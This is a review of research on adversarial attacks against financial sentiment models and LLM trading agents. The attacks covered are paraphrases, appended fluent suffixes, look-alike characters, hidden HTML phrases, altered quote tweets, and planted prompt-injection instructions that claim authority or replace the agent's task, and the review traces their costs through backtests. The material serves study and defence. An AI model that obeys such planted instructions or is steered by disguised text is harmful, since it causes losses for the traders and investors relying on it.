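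According to tommijohnsen, FinBERT changed its label for 30 percent of the PhraseBank sentences, 54 percent of the tweets and 50 percent of the SEntFiN headlines. FinGPT changed its label for 22 percent of the PhraseBank sentences and a little over 40 percent of each of the other two sets. On PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2 to 71.0 percent and FinGPT's from 99.2 to 78.5 percent. FinBERT's starting accuracy is close to what Araci measured on sentences whose annotators all agreed, so the test probably used the clearest sentences in PhraseBank.

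The rates may be lower on PhraseBank because FinBERT was trained on those sentences. Tweets and headlines may also be harder to classify even without rewording, which would leave more of them close to the boundary between two labels. A change rate of 50 percent is consistent with either explanation.

The direction of a label change matters to a trader because a false neutral label removes a signal, while a false negative label can reverse a position. On the tweets and the SEntFiN headlines, about 35 percent of FinGPT's positive labels became neutral and fewer than 11 percent became negative. FinBERT's labels changed from positive to negative more often. Can Türetken's thesis reports mean absolute errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If neighbouring labels are one unit apart, a reversal adds twice as much to this error as a change to neutral.

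The successful paraphrases exposed a few recurring weaknesses:

- **Comparisons without a verb of direction.** If a sentence gives this year's profit and last year's but no word such as "rose", both models may miss the improvement.
- **Shrinking losses.** FinBERT can label a smaller loss as bad news when the verb is one that usually describes a decline.
- **Single words with two senses.** A forecast that places sales between two figures is neutral, but FinBERT may label it negative if the wording includes "fall" in the sense of "lie".

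Araci had already found FinBERT making mistakes of the second kind on ordinary sentences. The attack makes them happen on demand.

### White box or black box

Leippold and Turetken call their attack white-box, while tommijohnsen calls it "a pure black-box attack". The two terms describe different parts of the attack. The attacker does not compute gradients or train a model, which is why tommijohnsen calls it black-box. But computing the score $r$ requires the target's embedding of every paraphrase, which a classifier that returns only a label does not supply.

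Anyone can download FinBERT, so an attacker can easily meet this requirement if the targeted trader uses the public version. If a fund has trained its own classifier, an outsider would have to choose paraphrases using the public model and hope they also work on the fund's.

### How the number of attempts affects the rate

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea behind this attack into a mathematical problem and then reran the attack on FinBERT. Let $e_M$ be the target's embedding and $e_P$ the embedding of a reference model that stands in for meaning. The attacker looks for

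$$\max_{x'} \|e_M(x') - e_M(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e_P(x') - e_P(x)\| \le \eta,$$

where $\eta$ limits how far the meaning may appear to move. For small changes, they treat rewording as movement in a continuous space. If $u$ is such a movement, $u^\top B u$ is the squared shift in the reference embedding and $u^\top A u$ the squared shift in the target's. The attacker's greatest leverage is then

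$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

Suppose changing a verb shifts the reference embedding by 0.1 and FinBERT's by 0.5, while changing the word order shifts them by 0.2 and 0.4. The squared ratios of FinBERT's shift to the reference shift are 25 and 4. If the two kinds of change are independent, $\lambda^*$ is the larger ratio, 25, and with $\eta = 0.2$ the attacker can shift FinBERT's embedding by at most $0.2 \times \sqrt{25} = 1$.

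A large shift changes the label only if it goes towards the boundary with another label, and the most sensitive direction usually doesn't. Let $\Sigma_w$ be the largest squared shift towards the nearest competing label per unit of squared reference shift. In the tests with real paraphrases, $\lambda^*$ was typically about 30 times $\Sigma_w$, so FinBERT's embedding could move more than five times as far in its most sensitive direction as it could towards another label. This may explain why an attack that selects paraphrases by distance alone needs several tries.

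Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drew 200 PhraseBank sentences with unanimous labels and kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly. They could use 185 of these, with a median of 35 paraphrases each. When they picked four paraphrases per sentence at random, at least one changed FinBERT's label for about 11 percent of sentences. The share rose to 31 percent with 25 paraphrases and 39 percent with all of them.

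The last two figures have a sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. The result for 25 paraphrases is close to the 30 percent in tommijohnsen's review, but Leippold and Turetken tried three selected paraphrases, while the rerun counted any success among 25 random ones. The description of the rerun mentions filters for near-duplicates and embedding similarity but no separate check on sentiment.

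A paraphrase that changes a classifier's label proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that sentence. Even if every paraphrase tested fails, an untested one might succeed. Published attack success rates are therefore lower limits on what a more persistent attacker could achieve, provided that the successful paraphrases preserve the sentiment.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also propose an index of each sentence's fragility, $Z_w = \gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from the sentence's embedding to the boundary. Given one sentence that had a successful paraphrase within a typical distance and one that did not, the index ranked them correctly 91 percent of the time. But they computed the index from the embeddings of the same paraphrases, so a developer would still need to generate paraphrases to use it this way.

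### Adding text instead of rewording it

ChameleonAttack has the highest reported success rate of these attacks on FinBERT. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as preserving meaning. The attack leaves the original sentence unchanged and adds text after it.

The attack uses the target model's gradients, but there is no small step from one word to the next, so ChameleonAttack starts with a weighted mixture of words at each position in the added text. It adjusts the weights along the gradient and allows fewer words per mixture as the attack gets closer to its goal. Each mixture may contain about $e^2 \approx 7$ words while two parts of the target's output still differ from the intended output, and only one word once they all match. The resulting sequence is usually gibberish, so a second language model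 turns it into fluent text.

The 93.4 percent success rate in Liu and colleagues' abstract is the highest figure in their main table, for FinBERT on positive tweets. On PhraseBank, their attack averaged 92.5 percent against FinBERT. TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, reached 7 percent, and a randomly chosen suffix that the second model had made fluent reached 12.3 percent.

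Adding text can change a passage's meaning, so a more negative label may be correct if someone appends a gloomy clause to a cheerful headline. Liu and colleagues used embeddings to measure the similarity between the original and altered texts, which averaged 0.85 out of 1. This is weak evidence that the sentiment stayed the same, because "profit rose" and "profit fell" share a subject and can have similar embeddings. A language model, not human readers, rated how natural the texts sounded.

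The same caution applies to the finding that making the gibberish fluent lowered the success rate only from 93.1 to 92.5 percent. Sequences that exploit quirks of a particular model often stop working when rewritten, so the added text may have kept its effect because it expressed a different sentiment, which a human reader would also have noticed. A test with human readers could settle this.

### Small edits to models behind an interface

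In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can query a model but not inspect it. Their models sorted English news and Polish Wikipedia articles into four topics each. They did not test financial sentiment, so the results are more relevant to the attack method than to trading.

The attacker first estimates how much each word supports each topic, using a technique called SHAP that compares the model's output with and without the word. This requires the interface to return probabilities as well as a label. To push a text from topic A to topic B, the attacker ranks words by

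$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w),$$

where $S_A(w)$ and $S_B(w)$ are the word's contributions to the two topics. The attacker then replaces the highest-ranked words with synonyms or deletes letters from them. The altered text must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original.

In one example, the word "state" contributed 0.021 to world news and −0.019 to business. Replacing it with "commonwealth" made GPT-4o-mini classify the story as business. The story, about a recommendation that New York spend 14 billion dollars more on the city's schools, arguably fits neither topic well.

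The attacks rarely succeeded. On the English news, replacing words with synonyms changed a correct label for 2.3 percent of texts with a fine-tuned BERT model, 7.4 percent with OpenChat, an open-source chat model, and 7.7 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The chat models had received only a description of the topics, and they were also less accurate without an attack, at 85 percent compared with 95 percent for BERT. On the Polish articles, where all three models were 99 percent accurate, synonyms changed six of 358 labels for BERT, one for GPT-4o-mini and none for OpenChat. A model's confidence on the task seems to matter more here than its size.

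### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies differ in what they let the attacker change, how they check the meaning and what they count as a success:

| Study | Change to the text | Limit or check on meaning | Success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leippold and Turetken | Whole sentence reworded | GPT-4o checks the sentiment | New label within three tries | 30% (FinBERT, PhraseBank) |
| Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari | Whole sentence reworded | Limit on embedding distance | Correct label changes for any paraphrase | 31% with 25 paraphrases, 39% with all (FinBERT, PhraseBank) |
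| Liu and colleagues | Text appended | Average similarity of 0.85 | Output counted as compromised | 92.5% (FinBERT, PhraseBank) |
| Gniewkowski and colleagues | Words replaced by synonyms | Similarity of at least 0.95 | Correct topic becomes a wrong one | 2.3% (BERT, English news) |

The similarity limit alone could account for much of the difference. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's rerun, their reference model gave almost no paraphrase a similarity to its original above about 0.97. With that model, Gniewkowski and colleagues' limit of 0.95 would admit only paraphrases in the narrow range from 0.95 to about 0.97.

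The definition of success can change even within one paper. For classifiers, Liu and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by the number of texts. For trading and forecasting agents, they define "attack success rate" as the drop in accuracy. The accuracy of FinRobot, an agent running on the language model Qwen3-8B, fell from 89.4 to 36.2 percent, which they report as a success rate of 53.2 percent. If some answers went from wrong to right, the share of answers that changed was higher than 53.2 percent.

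### Sentences on which people disagree

A changed label is an error only if people would still give the reworded sentence its old label. Many of FinGPT's changes were from positive to neutral, and the PhraseBank annotators disagreed about that distinction roughly a quarter of the time. They rarely confused positive with negative, so FinBERT's changes between those two labels are harder to attribute to ambiguity.

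Researchers can reduce the problem by using only sentences with unanimous labels. PhraseBank comes in subsets based on how strongly annotators agreed, and some papers, such as *Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024), report results for more than one subset. But the annotators labeled only the original sentences, not the paraphrases. In a better test, new annotators would label both versions without knowing which was the original.

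GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for such annotators. On unaltered PhraseBank sentences, it matches the human label 81 percent of the time, according to FinLoRA's *general result*, a page of benchmark scores for financial language models. This suggests that GPT-4o and human readers set the boundaries between labels somewhat differently. The figure does not measure how well GPT-4o detects a change in sentiment between two versions of a sentence, since it could misjudge both versions in the same way.

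The search makes such differences more important. If 4 percent of GPT-4o's paraphrases change the sentiment, about 64 percent of sentences would have at least one such paraphrase among 25. An accurate classifier should represent those paraphrases differently from the original, which raises their score. The attacker would therefore tend to select them, and the reported rate would depend heavily on how many of them GPT-4o's final check rejects.

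### Training on altered sentences

A developer can add altered sentences with their correct labels to the training data, as Nehemya and colleagues did with prices. Gniewkowski and colleagues retrained BERT on altered versions of the Polish articles. Successful synonym attacks fell from six to one out of 358, but successful letter deletions fell only from 39 to 27. The researchers explain that BERT breaks a damaged word into different fragments each time, so the fragments in a new attack may not match any from training. BERT's accuracy on unaltered articles did not change.

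Adversarial training helped less against ChameleonAttack than against GCG, a method that appends optimised gibberish. Liu and colleagues found that training FinBERT this way lowered ChameleonAttack's success rate from 92.5 to 75 percent and GCG's from 75.4 to 40 percent. They suggest that the training would have to include examples of ChameleonAttack itself. Filters for improbable text caught about a third of the GCG attacks and 11 percent of the ChameleonAttack ones, as one would expect if the second model had made the text fluent.

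Such training may reduce accuracy less for text classifiers than for price models, which lost much of their advantage over guessing. In *Financial Sentiment Analysis*, adding sentences written by GPT-4 to the training data left accuracy the same or slightly better on PhraseBank sentences that all annotators had labeled the same way. However, the added sentences were ordinary examples, and training on attacks that target the model could have a different effect.

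Leippold and Turetken also suggest combining models of different designs, so that an attacker who chose a paraphrase for its effect on FinBERT would have to mislead the other models too. They further suggest converting every sentence to a standard form before classifying it. In a review, tommijohnsen doubts this proposal because financial language has no agreed standard form.

### Newer models

Much of this evidence concerns FinBERT, a small model from 2019. Nie and colleagues write that large language models resist adversarial attacks better, but the study they cite compared FinBERT with dictionaries. tommijohnsen makes a similar claim about the most capable current models, but the attack under review used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases and did not target it. The results for GPT-4o-mini on English news are a reason not to assume that a general-purpose model is more robust than a small one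 trained for the task.

Wang and Saxena included the more recent GPT-5, but they tested it on false news, not reworded sentences. A model can classify every paraphrase correctly and still treat an invented story as true, so success in one test does not predict success in the other.

### Who controls the wording

In *tripping up sentiment indicators*, klementoninvesting points out that funds typically take their text from official news feeds or directly from Twitter, so an outsider would have to break into the feed to reword it. But a company can reword its own announcements before releasing them, and Leippold notes that companies already adapt their disclosures to automated readers. An investor-relations department could run several accurate drafts through the public FinBERT and publish the one with the best score. That would look like ordinary editing, and there might be no false statement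 for a regulator to find.

According to the same blog, accidental variation is a more practical concern, because journalists at different outlets word the same news differently. The experiment by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari gives a rough estimate of its effect. At least one of four random paraphrases changed the label for 11 percent of sentences, so a single random paraphrase would have changed it for between about 3 and 11 percent. This is far below the 39 percent that an attacker could reach by trying all the paraphrases. But the experiment used sentences that every annotator had read the same way and FinBERT had classified correctly, and everyday news contains many less clear sentences.

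## Backtests that follow altered text through to profit and loss

A wrong sentiment label does not always cost a trader money. Other news can outweigh it, the trader may end up with the same position anyway, or the mistaken decision may turn out better than the right one. A backtest can measure the cost by turning each label into an order and calculating the order's gain or loss at historical prices.

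The news-driven trader described earlier gives a weight of 0.9 to its price forecast and 0.1 to the seven-day average of sentiment, and buys if the combined score exceeds 0.02. In this invented example, it has a million dollars and puts $100,000 into each purchase. The price model forecasts a 0.4 percent rise in a company's share price. Ten headlines about the company appear today. The classifier would normally score each at 0.6, but an attacker makes it score some or all of them at −0.9.

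| Average sentiment on the six previous days | Headlines altered today | Combined score | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.046 | Buy |
| 0.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.044 | Buy |
| 0.4 | 10 of 10 | 0.025 | Buy |
| 0.2 | None | 0.029 | Buy |
| 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 0.008 | None |

The order changes only in the last case. If the share then rises 3 percent while the trader would have held it, the attack costs the trader 3,000 dollars, or 0.3 percent of the account. If the share falls 3 percent, the attack saves the trader the same amount. Suppose 55 percent of purchases like this one gain 3 percent and the rest lose 3 percent. The trader then earns an average of 300 dollars per purchase, so an attacker who cancels one can expect to cost the trader 300 dollars.

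Turning the purchase into a short sale would cost the trader twice as much on average, but altering one day's headlines cannot cause that here. The combined score would have to fall by more than 0.04, and completely reversing one day's sentiment moves it by less than 0.03.

Researchers were tracing the effects of altered inputs through to trade orders before large language models became common in trading. In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) used a forecasting model's gradients to find changes in sentiment or market data that distort its forecasts, and examined the effects on trade execution.

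### One added tweet

The victim model in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* uses recent tweets about a share and its recent prices to predict whether the price will rise or fall the next day. The attacker quotes an existing tweet about the share, replaces one word and posts the result. The attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, so the model receives both the original and the altered copy.

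The attacker has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement from a list of near-synonyms. Let $m$, $z$ and $u$ record these choices as zeros and ones, and let $q(m,z,u)$ stand for the quote tweets that result. The attacker looks for the choices that minimise an attack loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is low when the forecast is wrong:

$$\min_{m,z,u} \mathcal{L}\left(f(C \cup q(m,z,u),\; P)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le b_s, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} \le b_w \text{ for each tweet } i.$$

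Here $f$ is the victim model, and $C$ and $P$ are the share's recent tweets and prices. The variable $m_i$ is 1 if the attacker quotes tweet $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the attacker replaces word $j$ of that tweet. The limits $b_s$ and $b_w$ cap the number of altered tweets and the number of altered words in each. The union sign means the attacker adds text without removing any.

To make gradients usable, the researchers let $m$ and $z$ take values between 0 and 1 and represented each replacement as a weighted mixture of synonyms. ChameleonAttack also used a weighted mixture. In the joint method, gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and the attacker then keeps the options with the highest weights. A second, greedy method tests which tweet and which word increase the prediction error most, and uses the mixture only to choose the synonym.

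Both methods use the victim's gradients, but an attacker who may change only one word could work without them. If a share gets 20 tweets in a day, each with 12 words and ten synonyms per word, there are 2,400 possible quote tweets, and anyone who can query the model could try them all. If the attacker alters one word in each of two tweets, there are about 2.7 million combinations, and gradients become much more useful.

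The researchers attacked three models trained on tweets from 2014 and 2015 about 88 stocks. Stocknet is a published model that compresses each day's tweets and prices into a short list of numbers. FinGRU and FinLSTM process the text the same way but use simpler recurrent networks for the forecast. The table gives the share of correct forecasts that became wrong when the researchers added one tweet with one word replaced.

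| Victim | Random replacement | Joint method | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Deleting a word was less effective. Against FinLSTM, the computed deletions succeeded about 12 percent of the time, no better than random ones. Adding more altered tweets or words helped only a little. The same method worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original, presumably because the original no longer counteracted it.

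The researchers conclude from this last comparison that the attack does not transfer between editing and adding. They did not test transfer between models, so the results do not show whether a tweet built on Stocknet would also mislead FinGRU. Some replacements changed the meaning of the text. One removed the word "buy" from a list of recommended shares, so a more negative forecast was reasonable.

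To estimate the financial damage, the researchers simulated a trader that starts with 10,000 dollars. Each day it buys the shares that Stocknet predicts will rise and sells them the next day, never selling short. The paper gives final values of 75 percent without the attack and 43 percent with it, and calls the difference an additional loss of 3,200 dollars. The trader apparently lost a quarter of its money even without the attack. The additional loss is 32 percent of the starting capital, and more than two fifths of what the account held at the end without the attack.

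A real attacker would probably do less damage with the same tweets. The researchers attacked only correct forecasts, which nobody can identify in advance. If the simulation followed the same rule, every successful attack caused either a missed gain or a losing purchase, and none helped the trader by accident. The data also exclude days when a share rose by less than 0.55 percent or fell by less than 0.5 percent, so every wrong forecast came on a day with a larger price move.

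The damage also came from many attacks. The test set contains 1,408 forecasts, and the paper puts the best accuracy for such models at about 60 percent. At that accuracy, a 16.8 percent success rate means about 140 changed forecasts.

### Headlines altered on a single day

Rizvani and colleagues limited their attacker to one company's headlines on one day. Their study, published at the machine-learning security conference SaTML in 2026, uses the trader with the weighted score described earlier. The trader started with a million dollars and traded shares in ten large American companies, including Nvidia, Tesla and Exxon Mobil, from February 2024 to April 2025. It made at most one decision per stock per day, and the backtest deducted commissions and an allowance for imperfect execution prices. The headlines came from Refinitiv, a financial news vendor.

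Without an attack, the trader with FinBERT as its language model earned 19.2 percent over the 14 months. A version that used only the price forecast earned 7.9 percent.

The researchers tested two changes that a human reader would not notice. In the first, the attacker replaces letters in the company's name with look-alike characters from another alphabet. The computer receives different characters, so the language model may fail to match the headline to a company. In the second, the attacker adds a short negative phrase to the web page's code and marks it so that browsers do not display it. Software that extracts all the text from the page passes the phrase to the model along with the headline.

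The system normally matched eight of the nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024 to the company. With look-alike characters it matched none, although the headlines' sentiment scores hardly changed. The hidden phrase made seven positive headlines negative and moved the average score of all nine from 0.50 to −0.89. If the system counts a day without recognised news as zero, the look-alike characters lowered Nvidia's seven-day average by about 0.06 and the hidden phrase by about 0.20.

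The researchers then ran the backtest again for every share and every day with at least one headline, about 8,000 runs in all. In each run they altered one share's headlines on one day and left everything else alone. The results with FinBERT were:

| | Look-alike characters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in final return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
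| Largest loss | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The paper's introduction gives 67 percent for the hidden text. The 99.1 percent measures failures to recognise the company, not wrong sentiment labels. About 10 percent of headlines failed this test without an attack. FinBERT can only label sentiment, and the paper does not make clear which model matched headlines to companies in this version of the system.

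In a typical run, the attack reduced the trader's return from about 19 percent to between 15 and 16 percent, or by 30,000 to 40,000 dollars. Hidden text lowered the return in 77.3 percent of runs. Look-alike characters sometimes raised it, by as much as 4.58 points. The average size of the change, whether a gain or a loss, was 4.46 points, while the average net loss was 3.67 points. If both averages are right, the attack raised the return in at least one run in twelve.

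The abstract describes the 17.7 points as a reduction in annual returns, but the figure covers all 14 months. In the worst case, the trader earned about 1.5 percent over that period instead of 19.2 percent. The annualized return fell from about 16.3 percent to 1.3 percent, or 15 points.

An operator would have trouble noticing either the typical or the worst loss, because the account still made a profit and nobody could see what it would have earned with the original headlines.

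### How one day can cost 17.7 points

The worst case for both attacks came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. The paper does not follow this run trade by trade, but its other results rule out the simplest explanations.

The missing news was probably not worth that much. News added 11.3 points to the trader's return over the whole test. If the average loss of 3.67 points measured the value of one company's headlines on one day, three such days would account for almost all of that gain. A single missed purchase is also unlikely to explain the loss. If the trader had put a tenth of its capital into Tesla, the share price would have had to rise 177 percent while the trader held it.

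Rizvani and colleagues attribute the losses to a cascade, in which one wrong decision redistributes the trader's money and so affects later decisions. An altered day stays in the seven-day average for a week, so it can change several decisions about the same share. The trader also uses the same cash to buy all ten shares.

Suppose a trader with a million-dollar account puts 200,000 dollars into each purchase, so it can hold five positions at once. Without the attack, it buys Tesla, sells a few days later at the same price, and uses the money to buy a second stock that then gains 40 percent. The attack cancels the Tesla purchase, so the trader buys a third stock instead. It still holds that stock when the signal to buy the second one arrives, and has no cash left to buy it. If the third stock's price doesn't change, the attack has cost the trader 80,000 dollars, or 8 percent of the account,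 even though the cancelled Tesla trade would have made nothing. Another missed gain of the same size would bring the loss close to the worst case. The trader also invests a fixed fraction of its capital each time, so an early loss makes later purchases smaller.

The dates fit this explanation. The largest gain came from altering Nvidia headlines on 29 February, one day after the worst case. Both days fall near the start of the test, when a changed trade has the most time to affect later ones. The two attacks on Tesla produced equal losses, even though one removes the news and the other makes it negative. They probably changed the same order in the same way, making the two runs identical from then on.

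If such a small disturbance typically moves the final return by more than 4 points, the return without an attack must also depend partly on luck. A control that cancelled one purchase at random would show how much of the average loss any disturbance would cause. In the earlier price experiment that Apruzzese and Rizvani summarised, a little over 60 percent of small changes lowered the final return. The 77.3 percent for hidden text is higher, which suggests that the false sentiment did some harm of its own, but the two experiments used different traders.

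### Differences between language models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with other language models in place of FinBERT. The abstract mentions nine models, but the tables list ten, including FinBERT. The changes in return below are absolute values, so they include runs in which the trader gained.

| Model | Return without attack | Drop in company recognition (points) | Average change in return, look-alikes (points) | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Average change in return, hidden text (points) |
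|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 16.8% | 8.3 | 0.5 | 40.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 44.5 | 2.0 | 43.0% | 2.1 |
| O3 Pro | 16.5% | 48.6 | 2.2 | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| 4o-mini-high | 16.1% | 58.7 | 2.6 | 80.7% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 58.9 | 2.6 | 45.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 75.3 | 3.5 | 46.0% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 79.2 | 3.8 | 86.0% | 3.9 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 79.7 | 3.9 | 85.0% | 4.0 |
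| FinGPT | 17.0% | 80.4 | 4.0 | 84.0% | 4.1 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 89.1 | 4.5 | 65.6% | 3.2 |

OpenAI's O3 was by far the most resistant to look-alike characters. The researchers say this is because its reasoning let it recognise and correct the foreign letters. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because O3 Pro is also a reasoning model and its company recognition fell from 95 to 46 percent.

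The paper also reports how often each attack affected the trader, but this measure is less informative than it seems. For look-alike characters, the percentage of "days impacted" equals the drop in company recognition to one decimal place for all nine models other than FinBERT. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, because the first is based on days, the second is based on headlines, and the number of headlines varies from day to day. The researchers may have counted a day as affected whenever recognition failed, whether or not the order changed. For FinBERT, they report a changed decision in every run, which is surprising for a trader with a threshold and a seven-day average. In the example at the start of this section, completely reversing the day's news still left one of the two purchases in place.

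The hidden-text results are harder to interpret. The hidden phrase reversed the sentiment of almost twice as many headlines for O3 Pro as for GPT-4o, yet O3 Pro's returns changed slightly less. The phrase was negative and reversed 46 percent of GPT-4o-mini's labels, yet that model's average score rose by 0.02. The paper does not explain either result. O3 became more confident when it read the hidden text, which shows that a model's confidence is a poor warning sign of manipulation.

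O3, the most resistant model, returned 2.4 points less than FinBERT without an attack. An attack using look-alike characters on an average day lowered FinBERT's return by 3.67 points and O3's by no more than 0.5. Switching to O3 would therefore raise the expected return only if the chance of one such attack during the 14 months were above roughly 70 percent. The 2.4-point difference may itself be luck, because one altered day can change the return by a similar amount.

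Rizvani and colleagues tested the general-purpose models in July and August 2025, so the ranking does not cover anything released since.

### What the size of the loss depends on

The 17.7-point loss is the worst case, which the researchers found by testing each day and share afterwards. An attacker who picks a day at random can expect the average loss. The loss can also depend on the share. Look-alike characters in Nvidia headlines caused an average loss of about 1.7 points, less than half the figure for all ten companies, while hidden text caused a loss of about 3.2 points, the same as for the others.

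Position size matters at least as much, but the paper does not report it, the threshold, or the weights on price and news. The researchers set all of these on earlier data and kept them fixed. Smaller positions would reduce the direct cost of a wrong order and leave more cash for later purchases, which would weaken the cascade. Repeating the runs with several position sizes would show how much the cascade weakens.

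The hidden phrase was always negative, so it could only make the trader buy less or sell more. That is costly when prices rise, as they mostly did for large American technology shares in 2024, but it could protect the trader when prices fall. Look-alike characters can hide bad news as well as good, so in a falling market the trader might keep a share it should have sold. The researchers did not test a positive hidden phrase or compare rising and falling markets.

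The loss also depends on how useful the news was, because a trader that gains little from news has less to lose when the news is false. In this backtest, news more than doubled the trader's return, but Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Impact of LLMs news Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction*, write that researchers still don't clearly understand how much news sentiment helps to predict prices.

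Backtests replay past prices, which do not react to the trader's orders. This matters little for a million-dollar account that trades some of the world's most liquid shares. It would matter if many traders read the same altered headline, because their combined selling could push the price down and cause losses for people who never saw it. The attacker could also profit by selling first. An attacker who targets a single small account gains nothing from lowering its return unless they have some other reason to want that.

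### Cleaning text before a model reads it

Text normalisation converts text to a standard form before the model receives it. The software can counter look-alike characters by replacing each foreign letter with the ordinary one it resembles, but it needs a list of look-alikes to do this. Standard Unicode normalisation is not enough, because it merges different encodings of the same character but keeps Latin and Cyrillic letters distinct even when they look identical.

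Rizvani and colleagues built such a filter for the substitutions they had used. It stopped the attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could evade it by using characters not on its list, and a longer list might damage genuine headlines, since some punctuation marks resemble letters. A more cautious filter could flag any company name that mixes alphabets and leave the decision to a person.

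The equivalent defence against hidden text is to give the model only what a reader would see on the page. This is harder than deleting one kind of tag, because web pages can hide text in several ways. The researchers recommend that news vendors keep the original code and an image of the displayed page so that an auditor can compare them.

Both defences remove a difference between what people see and what the model reads, so they do not stop ordinary false statements, which contain no such difference. Normalisation would pass on an invented report of layoffs written in plain letters unchanged, as it would the quote tweet with one replaced word. Checking such a report requires evidence about who published it or whether it is true. Wang and Saxena found that visible false news changed 62 percent of a trading agent's decisions, and they conclude that no filter can separate such news from real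 news by content alone.

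## Tests of single language-model traders given false news

A trading agent built on a language model may ignore planted instructions but still act on false news, because its task is to trade on news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested both attacks in about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American stocks, from Apple and Exxon Mobil to smaller companies such as Lumentum. False information changed the agent's decision in 62 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for planted instructions.

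### The agent and the test

The agent is the 130-line program around GPT-4o-mini described earlier. Its prompt makes it a trend follower that leans towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day moving averages and towards selling when it is below both. The researchers added their false items to the day's news in this prompt.

For each stock, the researchers first recorded the agent's decision without a false news item, using a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness. In the main test, they ran each attack ten times at a temperature of 0.1, which allows slight variation. The attack success rate is the share of these runs in which the action or the number of shares differs from the recorded decision. Changes to the profit target or stop-loss do not count.

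Random variation in the model's answers would also count as success under this criterion. To check for this, Wang and Saxena repeated the decisions ten times per stock without any false item, at a temperature of 0.1. None of the 150 answers differed from the recorded ones, so random variation explains little or none of the 62 percent.

The control does not show the effect of adding harmless text. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this in a study of forecasting. They planted machine-written articles in a news archive that small language models searched before estimating the probability of real events. When one model's estimate was below 50 percent, five articles supporting "yes" pushed it above 50 percent in 74 percent of cases, and five balanced articles on the same subject did so in 30 percent. Some of the changed trading decisions might have happened after any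 prominent item about the company, true or false.

### False reports and planted instructions

Wang and Saxena wrote five versions of each kind of text and tried every version on every stock:

| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One false fact, such as an arrest or a resignation | 79.1% |
| A false panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
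| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Claims about market mood, without facts | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Instructions that claim authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instructions that replace its task | 16.9% |
| Instructions to bypass its trading rules | 8.9% |
| Instructions to misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| **All planted instructions** | **13.8%** |

The paper's introduction reports a 4.5-fold gap, which is 61.7 divided by 13.8. But the 13.8 percent success rate for planted instructions includes instructions to misuse tools, which could not work as intended because this agent has no tools. Without them, the success rate is 16.2 percent and the gap shrinks to 3.8-fold, which Wang and Saxena treat as the more cautious figure.

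Both ratios depend on the texts the researchers wrote, and a real attacker would use the best text available instead of an average one. The planted instructions changed about half of the decisions on Amazon and on Nebius, a cloud-computing company, but none on Apple. An attacker could do more with an injected command if the agent had tools, so the 14 percent figure is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that can, for example, transfer money.

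### The decision the agent would have made anyway

Without an attack, the agent would have waited on ten of the stocks and bought the other five. False information changed 68 percent of the decisions to wait and 48 percent of the decisions to buy. The difference was much larger for false indicator panels, which succeeded 91 percent of the time when the agent would otherwise have waited and 12 percent when it would have bought. The researchers had written the panels to look favourable, so they could prompt a new purchase but gave an agent that was already buying little reason to change its order. Single false facts succeeded 69 percent of the time when the agent would have waited and 100 percent when it would have bought.

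The choice of stock mattered more than the kind of false information. Attack success rates ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. The agent's intended action explains part of this range, since it intended to wait on all six of the most vulnerable stocks, but it also intended to wait on Microsoft, the least vulnerable. Each stock had only one intended action on the test date, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the company from that of the intended action. In a test on another date, the agent intended to buy Amazon and Tesla, which suggests that a ranking of vulnerable stocks would soon become outdated.

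How much a cautious trading policy helped also depended on the agent's intended action. In a smaller test on five stocks, attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time against an agent with an "aggressive" prompt and 28 percent of the time against one with a "conservative" prompt. The conservative agent never changed its decision on the three stocks where it would have waited, but attacks still succeeded 70 percent of the time on the two it would have bought.

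The success criterion can hide or exaggerate an attack's effect. When the agent already held shares, the measured success rate was zero, but only because the agent would have sold them even without an attack. A false report of bad news would have produced the same order. The criterion may exaggerate the effect when an agent with no shares switches from waiting to selling. The prompt describes selling only as a way to close a position, so the order may have counted as a success without leading to a trade.

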